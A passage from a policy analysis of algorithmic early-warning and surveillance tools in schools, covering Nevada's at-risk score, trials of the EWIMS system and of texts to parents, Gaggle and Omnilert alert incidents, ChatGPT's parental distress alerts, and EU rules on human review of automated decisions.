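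In Wisconsin, a counsellor who knew that a pupil labelled green was in trouble could help that pupil despite the label. The department stated that the DEWS score was not the same as the legal category of ["Children At Risk"]. A Nevada teacher can also help a pupil who scores just above the cut-off, but the school must find the money elsewhere, because the teacher's knowledge comes too late to affect which pupils count for funding.

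There is a case for keeping teachers out of that decision, because schools that received $3,294 for each pupil they nominated would have a reason to nominate as many as possible. A uniform rule prevents that. But a rule that nobody can override in individual cases needs more checking beforehand than advice does. At a minimum, districts would need to know the weights, have time to correct records before the count, and be able to ask someone outside the company to review a disputed score.

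### Nevada reconsiders

In December 2024 the Nevada State Board of Education, which can choose the measures used to define "at risk", asked for an analysis of the score. By July 2025 one of its subcommittees was modelling alternatives based on homelessness and on whether a pupil's family receives Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to the board's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025). That September the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) heard that the board had also considered chronic absence. These categories would be easier for a school to check, but they might cover more pupils and so leave less money for each.

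Nevada still relied on the GRAD score in December 2025. In April 2026, the commission's working group on at-risk funding was waiting for data on the results of current funding before recommending changes, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). At the same meeting, the commission voted to base this funding on a count from the current year. Schools would then receive the money while more of the flagged pupils still qualify, but the change would not give schools information about how the score works.

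## Randomised trials of warnings sent to school teams and to parents

The Wisconsin study was too imprecise to show whether a warning label helps a pupil graduate. Randomised trials of two simpler kinds of warning have produced clearer evidence about absence and failed courses. One kind goes to a team of school staff and the other to a parent by text message. Both apply fixed rules to records that schools already keep, instead of using a machine-learned score like Wisconsin's or Nevada's.

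### Rules that staff can check by eye

The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) flags American high-school pupils on attendance, behaviour and course grades. *High School Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Implementation Guide* (Scala, Husby-Slater and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual thresholds. The system flags a pupil who misses at least 10% of teaching time, fails any course, or has a grade average of 2.0 or lower on a four-point scale. Districts set their own threshold for behaviour, such as a number of suspensions.

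A pupil whose tenth absence falls on the 98th day of the school year has crossed the attendance threshold, and anyone with the register can confirm it. Unlike Wisconsin's model, the rules don't use race or family income. Staff look at these only afterwards, to check whether one group has an unusual number of flags.

Checking a flag this way confirms that the record is right but doesn't show whether the pupil is likely to fail. The guide cites a 2016 study in which the most accurate thresholds differed among three Ohio districts, so a school that copies the usual thresholds may flag too many pupils or too few.

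Staff also cannot tell from a flag alone why a pupil is struggling. At one school in the guide, more first-year pupils than usual were failing biology, regardless of who taught them. The team found that a change in the order of science courses had left out material the pupils needed. Biology teachers added that material, and far fewer pupils failed a year later.

### What the team does

EWIMS combines the flags with a routine of seven steps:

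1. The school forms a team that includes people with authority over staff and pupils.
2. Someone loads attendance and grades into the software.
3. The team reviews the flags, at least after the first 20 or 30 days of the year and after each grading period.
4. Members look for causes, for example by talking to teachers, the pupil or the family.
5. The team assigns help from a list of what the school offers.
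6. It checks whether the pupil is improving and changes the help if not.
7. It reviews how well the whole process is working.

The team should meet at least once a month. Members use their professional judgement to choose the help, and a flag does not set a default.

### The trial in 73 high schools

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested EWIMS in three Midwestern states. They randomly assigned 37 schools to use it in 2014–15 and 36 to carry on as usual for another year. The schools had 37,671 pupils in their first or second year.

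| Share of pupils who | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Were suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

An average EWIMS school had about 500 pupils in these two years, so the first two results amount to about 20 fewer pupils with chronic absence and 25 fewer with a failed course. Average grades were slightly higher, at 2.98 against 2.87, but the share of pupils short of credits was no different. Perhaps the pupils who avoided a failed course would have earned enough credits anyway.

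These gains are surprising because few schools carried out the routine properly. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary from the federally funded laboratory that ran the trial, reports that only two schools implemented the full model at a moderate or high level. Eight stopped using it during the year. Schools had trouble importing data, lost trained staff and lacked time.

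The workload helps to explain this. At the rates in the other schools, about 130 pupils in an average school would have failed a course. A team that tried to discuss them all in a one-hour meeting would have less than half a minute for each.

EWIMS schools were more likely than the other schools to report having a dedicated team and a warning system, but they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help. The team may have directed the same help to different pupils, or staff may have paid more attention to absence. If either is true, a school might get much of the benefit without following all seven steps. But hardly any school tried the full routine, so it is equally possible that it would achieve more.

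American Institutes for Research, the organisation behind the trial, had an interest in the result because it publishes the EWIMS guide and trained the schools, as well as administering REL Midwest. Its plan for the trial, *Evaluation of the Early Warning and Intervention Monitoring System* (2014), kept the evaluators separate from the staff who supported the schools. This reduces the risk of bias but does not replace a repeat of the trial by outsiders.

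### Later studies of school teams

A second randomised trial, of a similar system, had less favourable results. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) compared ninth-graders in 41 schools over two years. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US education department, a school-based facilitator gave the team its data and helped it plan. The researchers found no significant effect on attendance rates or credits earned, the two main outcomes they had chosen in advance. Chronic absence was lower in schools using the system, but course failure was not. The researchers think the comparison schools had already adopted similar practices, which would have left little difference to detect.

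The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) guide cites this trial as support but mentions only the fall in chronic absence. Evidence for ESSA, a website that reviews school programmes, rates the evidence for EWIMS as "strong" on the basis of one study.

Chronic absence also fell, by 3.9 percentage points, in a non-randomised comparison of similar districts published by the Institute of Education Sciences. Discipline, credits and test results did not improve in the first year. These findings fit those of the two randomised trials, in which a fall in chronic absence was the only effect found in both.

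Mac Iver and colleagues found an effect on chronic absence but not on attendance as a whole. The threshold that defines chronic absence may be part of the reason. Suppose 4% of pupils cut their absence from 11% of school time to 9%. The chronic absence rate falls by four percentage points, but average attendance rises by less than a tenth of a point. A team that concentrates on pupils near the threshold could therefore reduce chronic absence substantially while adding little time in class.

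### Text messages to parents

Bergman and Chan (2021), in *Leveraging Parents through Low-Cost Technology*, sent alerts to parents instead. Their trial began in 2015 in 22 middle and high schools in Kanawha County, West Virginia. Software read the teachers' online gradebook and sent three kinds of text:

- on Mondays, the number of assignments the child had missed in each course the week before
- on Wednesdays, the number of classes missed
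- on the last Friday of the month, any course average below 70%

Parents could already find all this information on a website, but only about a third had ever logged in. In the comparison group, 53% of the parents surveyed believed their child had missed no assignments that semester, but only 20% of the children had missed none.

The trial covered 1,137 pupils. The researchers randomly assigned whole grades within schools to receive the texts or not, which made pupils in the comparison group less likely to be affected by a classmate's texts. Families in the text group received an average of 52 messages over the school year.

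Pupils in the comparison group failed an average of 0.97 courses. The texts reduced this by 0.27, or more than a quarter, mainly by turning failing grades into Cs. Pupils also attended about 34 more classes, a rise of 12%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 66. Most of the benefit was in high schools, where failed courses fell by 0.50 from an average of 1.42. Middle schools showed no significant improvement.

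Scores on state maths and reading tests did not change. Those tests did not count towards pupils' grades, and high-school pupils spent 67 to 80 minutes on exams meant to take 210. Scores on teachers' own tests rose by 0.10 standard deviations. Teachers probably did not mark more generously to avoid complaints, because the researchers did not tell them which families received texts, and they did not give more full marks for participation or excuse more missed work. However, a parent who rang the school could have revealed that they received texts.

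It is less clear what parents did with the messages. More parents contacted the school, but the increase was mostly among parents of middle-school pupils, whose results did not improve. The texts did not significantly change how many parents talked to their child about schoolwork every day or took away privileges. They did give parents of high-school pupils a more accurate idea of their child's maths grades. Pupils may have worked harder because they knew their parents would find out. The survey behind most of these findings reached only 40% of parents, so it could easily have missed a change at home.

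The 32,472 texts cost about $63 in total. A school without an online gradebook would pay about $7 per pupil for the system and training. Neither figure includes the time teachers spend entering marks. The messages continued into a second year, and the gains lasted, although floods had disrupted the county's schools. Bergman had previously been a paid adviser to the gradebook company.

Other trials suggest that giving parents information often helps, though not always by much. The Hechinger Report describes a trial with 28,000 high-risk pupils in which personalised attendance information cut chronic absence by 10%. Each extra day of attendance cost $5 to $10, compared with $100 to $150 for mentoring. Bergman and Chan note that a mailed version of this approach raised attendance by about one day per pupil, too little to improve performance. *Reducing parent-school information gaps and improving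 education outcomes* (Berlinski, Busso and colleagues, 2016) found some evidence that texts to parents in Chile also helped classmates. The West Virginia trial found no such effect on classmates.

### A team or a parent

| | EWIMS team | West Virginia parent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert | The team and school leaders see every pupil's flags; teachers see those of their own pupils | One parent or guardian |
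| Who may act on it | The team, by assigning help | The parent, at home or by contacting the school |
| Who can stop it | The team can decide that a flag needs no response; the school can drop the system | The parent can end the messages by replying "stop" |
| Who is told | The pupil and family, sometimes only after the team has chosen the help | The parent; the researchers describe no notice to the pupil |

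A team can do things that no parent can, such as moving a pupil to another class or fixing a biology course. But it may act on a poor understanding of the pupil's life. The guide encourages teams to talk to families, yet it also tells them to find a free place and a gap in the timetable before discussing the plan with the pupil and parents. By then the team may be reluctant to change the plan.

Parents may know at once that an absence was a hospital appointment. They are also the only people who check the text, because no staff member reads it before it goes out. If a teacher enters a wrong mark, the mistake goes straight to the family. Parents also hear nothing until a teacher enters something, and the county required teachers to update grades only every six to nine weeks.

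In the West Virginia trial, texts to parents had larger effects on failed courses and attendance in poorer neighbourhoods. Richer families might have been expected to benefit most, since a warning does not give parents the means to fix a problem. Bergman (2019), in *How behavioral science can empower parents to improve children's educational outcomes*, also argues that parents have limited attention for complicated tasks with distant rewards, and that poverty makes this worse. The neighbourhood analysis was exploratory, and every family in the trial had answered the phone and agreed to take part, so it provides little evidence about parents who are hard to reach.

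### What an older pupil can refuse

Neither trial's documents mention asking pupils for consent. The consent forms in the EWIMS plan were for school staff who answered questions, while pupils' data came from state, district and school records. In West Virginia, the researchers asked parents for consent by letter and phone. A 17-year-old there had no more say than an 11-year-old over whether a parent received a message about every missed class.

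Some pupils opt out by stopping messages from reaching their parents. BOLD's *Engaging parents through technology improves academic outcomes* describes a mother in an earlier trial who stopped receiving texts because her son had changed the phone number.

EWIMS gives older pupils more chance to be heard, because the team can ask them what is wrong and set goals with them. The guide also says that some help, such as counselling, may need to stay private from other staff. But more adults see the pupil's record, and the pupil cannot opt out of the flags. The texts to parents share less information with fewer people. Missed homework is also less sensitive than self-harm, where a message to the wrong parent could put a pupil in danger.

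Whether parents take part depends on how a district enrols them. Bergman and Chan describe a later trial of the same texts with about 7,000 parents in Washington, DC. When the district enrolled parents automatically, fewer than 5% left. Significantly fewer parents took part when they had to sign up, even if they only had to reply to a text. Automatic enrolment reaches more of the families who might benefit, but staying enrolled is weak evidence that a parent has agreed to receive the texts.

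### Separating the alert from the response

Both trials measured the combined effect of an alert and people's response to it. A school deciding whether to adopt the whole package needs that figure, but it does not show whether the alerts themselves were useful, because a school could set up a team to help struggling pupils without flagging software. The table gives two invented sets of course-failure rates that both match the EWIMS result.

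| What the school has | If alerts and team both matter | If only the team matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 26% |
| Alerts only | 24% | 26% |
| Team only | 24% | 21% |
| Both | 21% | 21% |

The trial compared only the top and bottom rows, so its results cannot distinguish between these two cases. The researchers also planned not to record which pupils in the comparison schools got which help, because keeping those records would have made those schools more like the EWIMS schools.

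The West Virginia trial comes closer to isolating the effect of the alert, because the researchers added only the texts. It still cannot show which of the three messages mattered. Neither trial shows how many flagged pupils would have recovered without help, or whether the gains led to more graduations.

Another way to isolate the effect of a flag is to compare pupils just either side of a threshold, as in Wisconsin. Canbolat (2025) applied this method to absence in *Early warning for whom?*, and WSIPP, Washington State's public policy research institute, now pools that study with the two trials of school teams. But comparing pupils this way cannot show what a team adds.

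A trial with all four kinds of school would answer the question more directly. Advisers to the EWIMS trial suggested a related design that would have varied what the EWIMS schools did. American Institutes for Research decided against it because it feared that schools would not join if they could not choose how to help pupils and had to leave some flagged pupils without help.

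## Software that watches pupils' writing and school cameras

Schools also use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and laptops for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, and software that searches camera footage for guns. Mistakes by either kind can bring armed police, whereas a wrong text to a family about a missed assignment leads to little more than an awkward conversation. Both kinds can raise an alert within minutes, which might save a life but leaves little time for checking before somebody acts.

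### From a typed sentence to a response

Around 1,500 American school districts use the monitoring product Gaggle, according to New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. Its competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Alert. FindLaw reports that in Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle could scan pupils' email, documents and anything else in their school Google accounts.

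An alert can go through four steps, though not every product or district has them all.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Software looks for worrying words and images | Nobody in the individual case, though a district can change the settings |
| Supplier's check | An employee of the supplier may look at the match | That employee |
| School contact | Someone at the school or district receives the alert | The contact, by judging it a non-issue |
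| Response | A counsellor sees the pupil, or someone calls a parent or the police | The person responding, but the school cannot make the police drop a case |

Monitoring software sometimes removes pupils' files before anyone has checked them. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a photography class in Lawrence whose members had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity. The photos had already disappeared from their school accounts, so only students with copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong.

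Some systems can also bypass the school's check by notifying school officials and the police at the same time. Pupils use their accounts at home too, so an alert may come at night, when no counsellor is on duty and a police officer may be the only person available to visit. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Lurye that monitoring has made police a routine presence in pupils' lives, even in their homes.

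### Alerts that schools dismissed

Suppliers rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from districts' own records. Gaggle sent the Lawrence district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts about homework. Natasha Torkzaban, a student there, set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alarms.

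Officials therefore thought that more than 400 alerts deserved some attention. That share is higher than for many child-welfare scores, but the standard is lower, since a "real" issue need not involve danger. The records cannot show how many pupils in trouble wrote nothing that the software recognised.

The number of alerts varies widely between districts. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about a tenth of the district, between October 2023 and October 2024, according to a 2025 investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (republished by Value the Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*). At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four pupils. One pupil there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

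Polk County in Florida has more than 100,000 pupils, but officers told its school board that the safety programme had received about 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. That is roughly one a year for every 800 pupils. Vancouver's rate was about 80 times as high, but its pupils are unlikely to be that much more troubled. The programme in Polk County may have received only the most serious alerts, or the districts may have used different settings. A count of alerts means little unless the district also says at which step it counted them.

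### When the police receive the alert

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that same morning. Her mother told Lurye that the girl was interrogated, strip-searched and kept in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

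Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school system had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". Tennessee had passed a law that year, though, requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Staff can still decide that a joke is not a threat, but the law gives them a strong reason to report it when unsure and leaves the police to work out the context.

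A school may have no chance to intervene. One girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private post on the messaging app Snapchat. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours. At a school in West Palm Beach, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert had already detected it, and a fellow pupil told Lurye that someone took the two away about five minutes later.

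Police also respond to alerts about self-harm. Polk County's alerts led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to force people to have a mental health examination if they pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of these pupils may have been in serious danger, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. Nobody has published how these pupils fared afterwards.

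### What a correct alert can reveal

An alert can harm a pupil even when the danger it flags is real. In Durham, North Carolina, a Gaggle alert about self-harm led a pupil's family to learn that the pupil was LGBTQ+, an advocate told reporters. Vancouver's records showed that at least six pupils had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, according to Newsday.

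A reviewer who asks only whether the message shows real distress would forward alerts like these. Protecting the pupil also requires deciding what to disclose. A counsellor could tell parents that their child is at risk without showing them the text, and could first ask the child whether home is safe.

More people may see pupils' writing than the school intends. Gaggle saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert, and Vancouver accidentally gave reporters links to these files, which included pupils' descriptions of suicide attempts. The files had no password, so anyone with a link could read them.

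Many of the people under surveillance do not know it. Shahar Pasch, an education lawyer in Florida, told Lurye that pupils often think they are chatting privately. Parents may not know either. Tim Reiland, a father in Mississippi, told reporters he did not know that his children's previous schools in Oklahoma had used monitoring software.

### The case for monitoring

Schools and suppliers argue the software finds children adults would otherwise miss. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems said the software helps understaffed schools "be proactive rather than punitive". Anne Costello, a Lawrence school board member, defended it in 2024 as a trade-off "for the greater good".

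Chele Pierce, a high-school counsellor in Vancouver, said that even a false alarm is useful because it lets her build a relationship with a pupil she may not have met before. This is one counsellor's opinion, and the benefit depends on a counsellor handling the alert, since a police visit would be unlikely to have the same effect.

The software may well have helped rescue some pupils. If a pupil writes a suicide note at midnight, an alert may get an adult to them in time, which a monthly staff meeting could not. But a count of detected threats does not show how many pupils would have come to harm without the software, since a friend or teacher might have raised the alarm. The records from Lawrence, Vancouver and Polk County do not measure changes in self-harm or violence, and the 2025 investigation did not determine the long-term effect on safety.

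Such an effect would be hard to measure because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year, and monitoring would prevent two of those deaths. A district of 100,000 pupils would expect eight deaths instead of ten, but a count that small often varies by three or more by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million pupils with monitoring and as many without for a year. Hospital visits for self-harm are more common than deaths, so a study that measured them could be smaller.

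### The lawsuit in Lawrence

Students in Lawrence have tried to stop the monitoring altogether. Their lawyer demanded in May 2024 that the district end it. The district refused, and in July its board voted to renew the contract, according to The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School newspaper. Nine current and former students, many of them journalists or artists, sued in August 2025. They argue that scanning and removing their work violates their constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches, as well as a Kansas law on student publications. Judge Kathryn Vratil refused that month to issue an emergency order.

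In October the district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Its contract with the company had ended that summer, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. But the district had not told the court that it was now using ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of surveillance, as Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. The school board had not voted on the change. In other filings, the district argued that two of its officials had legal immunity and that the material Gaggle flagged was not protected speech, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*.

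The students asked for records about the switch under the state's open records law and got none. In April 2026 Vratil ruled that the district had broken that law (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*). She also rejected the argument that changing suppliers had ended the dispute, according to a blog post, Signegy's *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026). In June she found that the district had not acted in good faith. By July it owed about $113,000 for the students' legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*).

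The records rulings show how little control pupils have over such a system. The district could replace one product with another without a public vote, and the students needed a federal judge to make the district answer questions about the new one. The rulings leave open whether the monitoring is constitutional.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

A gun alert from a camera leaves even less time for checking. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a system called Omnilert in 2023, and by spring 2024 it covered all the county's public schools. The software searches images from more than 7,000 existing cameras for objects that look like guns. According to Matthews (2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), Omnilert's staff review likely matches and forward those that seem to need attention.

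The district's safety office then validates or cancels each alert and calls the police only about those it validates. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), principals and some other staff receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with three friends after football practice. They were eating Doritos their coach had given them. The times below come from the district.

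| Time | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert with images of Allen | The software and Omnilert's reviewers had treated a snack packet as a possible gun |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it | The principal did not notice the cancellation |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | The report reached the precinct without the cancellation |
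| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived | He was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The police reached the school 17 minutes after the people responsible had decided there was no threat. In the boys' account, which Simpson (2026) retells in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. The officers found no weapon, and one of them said, "It's the Omnilert". Early news reports mentioned only one boy in handcuffs, but the boys say in their lawsuit that officers handcuffed all four.

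### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the alert and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner, fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the image. A user doing this on a phone could miss the later text that cancelled the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

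The district's rules gave the principal no authority to validate an alert. But anyone who sees what looks like a gun can call the police, and staying silent about a real gun would have been a far worse mistake than calling about a false alarm. Sending the alert to more people "for awareness" therefore let more people set off an armed response. It added little protection, since the principal called 13 minutes after the alert, which would have been very late if the gun had been real.

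The police department's representative had helped cancel the alert, but the cancellation was recorded only in the Omnilert system, while the report was passed on by phone. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general noted that the district loses control over the alert once the police are involved. The officers who went to the school needed to hear about the cancellation from their precinct, which would have had to ask the safety office.

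Training was also weak. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and training senior school staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained all administrators that November. It also told them to take concerns directly to senior officials, and the police reminded school officers of the after-hours procedures.

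These changes should make a principal less likely to miss a cancellation, but they would do less for a patrol officer who hears only that someone has a weapon. Requiring the precinct to check the alert's status while officers are on their way would take almost no time, and it would not rely on every principal remembering the training. Allen and his friends are seeking something similar in a lawsuit they filed on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, they want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

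Allen, who is Black, had been holding something at an angle near his hip, and his hand position and the reflective packet together set off the alert. The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software reacts to objects and does not consider a person's race. This addresses the charge that the software singles out Black pupils by design, but it could still make mistakes about them more often. Ruling that out would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about White pupils, which no test of the software could show.

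### False guns and a missed one

Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. That account is accurate for the first few minutes. According to the boys' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Fewer than 1% of the alerts the district received over two years required a call to the police, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure unless most alerts carry much lower probabilities.

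The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. If the software flagged 100,000 objects, the district would receive about 4,000 alerts, and fewer than 40 of those would call for the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the problem, since some alerts showed replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, an officer responding to an alert that nobody has validated is very unlikely to find a real gun. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025) reports that another false alarm disrupted a school in the same county a few weeks after the Kenwood incident.

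The human checks filter out most false alarms before they reach the police, but they cannot catch a gun that the software misses. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert on its cameras. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that the system failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began and that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit it. Nobody has yet proved these claims in court.

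Camera systems sometimes find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cites a district whose system identified six real firearms. Baltimore County says Omnilert has helped prevent bad outcomes there. To judge whether the cameras make pupils safer, we would also need to know how many guns they missed and whether staff would have found the six anyway.

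### Chatbots that alert parents

Since September 2025, OpenAI has been able to warn parents when a teenager seems to be in distress while using ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the feature the month after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued it. A parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 must first link their accounts. If the software detects signs of possible self-harm, a small team of trained people at OpenAI reviews the situation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out.

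The reviewers can stop an alert, but they have never met the teenager and cannot ask a teacher what is going on. The Decoder reports that if no parent responds, OpenAI can contact the police or emergency services. OpenAI says it will share only what parents or emergency responders need to know, which could spare some teenagers the kind of exposure seen in Durham. A teenager can avoid the alerts by unlinking the account, but the parent then gets a notice.

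According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that some alerts will be false alarms and says it would rather send one than stay silent. It launched the feature without publishing an error rate, so parents could not tell how often the alerts were wrong. To produce a useful figure, OpenAI would need to follow up with families. Even then, it would rarely hear about teenagers whose distress the software had missed, so parents who receive no alert have little reason to feel reassured.

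## What the law requires of the human who decides

Agencies, schools and suppliers mostly chose for themselves how a person would check an alert, though the law sets a minimum standard in some places. In the European Union (EU) and the UK, people have extra rights when software makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. An EU law on AI will add duties for some systems from December 2027. The United States has no general rule about what a human reviewer must do, so protection there depends mainly on what happens to the child after the alert.

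An invented case shows how the rules differ. A school's software predicts that a 14-year-old boy will fail the year, gives him a red flag and recommends moving him to a slower maths class. A counsellor looks at the screen for 20 seconds and clicks "confirm" without opening his file, which contains a hospital letter explaining most of his absences. At this speed she can process 180 flags in an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would take 30 hours, and few schools would set aside that much time.

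### When a click does not count as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no rules, and Article 22 does not mention children.

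European data protection authorities said in joint guidance in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. The person checking must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The counsellor could have rejected the move but considered only the flag, so the decision probably counts as automated, even if the school argues that the counsellor made it. The school would then need one of the exceptions.

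*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber was fined €825 million over automated decisions under Article 22.

### A score that is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked what data SCHUFA held about her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

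In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who had been refused a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA had produced her score automatically, and a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court found that the word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, and that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score worked.

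The ruling makes it important for schools and child protection agencies to know how often staff depart from a score. The court set no percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. If counsellors confirm 98 of every 100 red flags, a court could reasonably conclude that the score determines the outcome. Allegheny County is outside EU law, but the same argument would be harder to make there because staff did not investigate between a fifth and a third of flagged cases, depending on the study. A high rate of agreement is imperfect evidence, because careful reviewers would confirm most flags from a very accurate system.

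It is unclear how far the ruling applies to schools. SCHUFA produced scores for its own business and sent them to other companies. A school's supplier usually processes data on the school's behalf, which leaves the school responsible for both the score and the decision. Parents can then ask the school about both, so a court might see less need to treat the score as a separate decision.

### What the AI Act covers

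The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by their intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve its results. The Act requires human oversight for systems in that category.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

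Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to open a file. If the school had trained the counsellor and given her a working "reject" button, it could argue that it had complied. A regulator could reply that oversight is not effective if the reviewer checks nothing. But the wording is mostly about what reviewers are able to do, and the counsellor failed by not using the abilities she had.

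The table gives the likely status of several kinds of system.

| What the software does | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Assigns pupils to a school, course or level of study | High-risk |
| Marks work that counts towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Helps decide which families qualify for an essential public service, or who gets it first | High-risk |
| Infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
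| Warns a teacher that a pupil may drop out | Doubtful |
| Scores a report of suspected child maltreatment | Doubtful |
| Scans pupils' writing for signs of self-harm | Doubtful |
| Searches camera images for guns | Doubtful |

Whether a dropout warning is high-risk depends on what the school does with it. According to the European Commission, software that tracks pupils' progress and gives teachers insights would fall outside the category for evaluating learning outcomes, but software that recommends a pupil's level of study would fall within it, even if staff can override the recommendation. The boy's case is therefore probably high-risk. If the flag had only prompted the counsellor to talk to him, the school would have a better argument that these duties did not apply.

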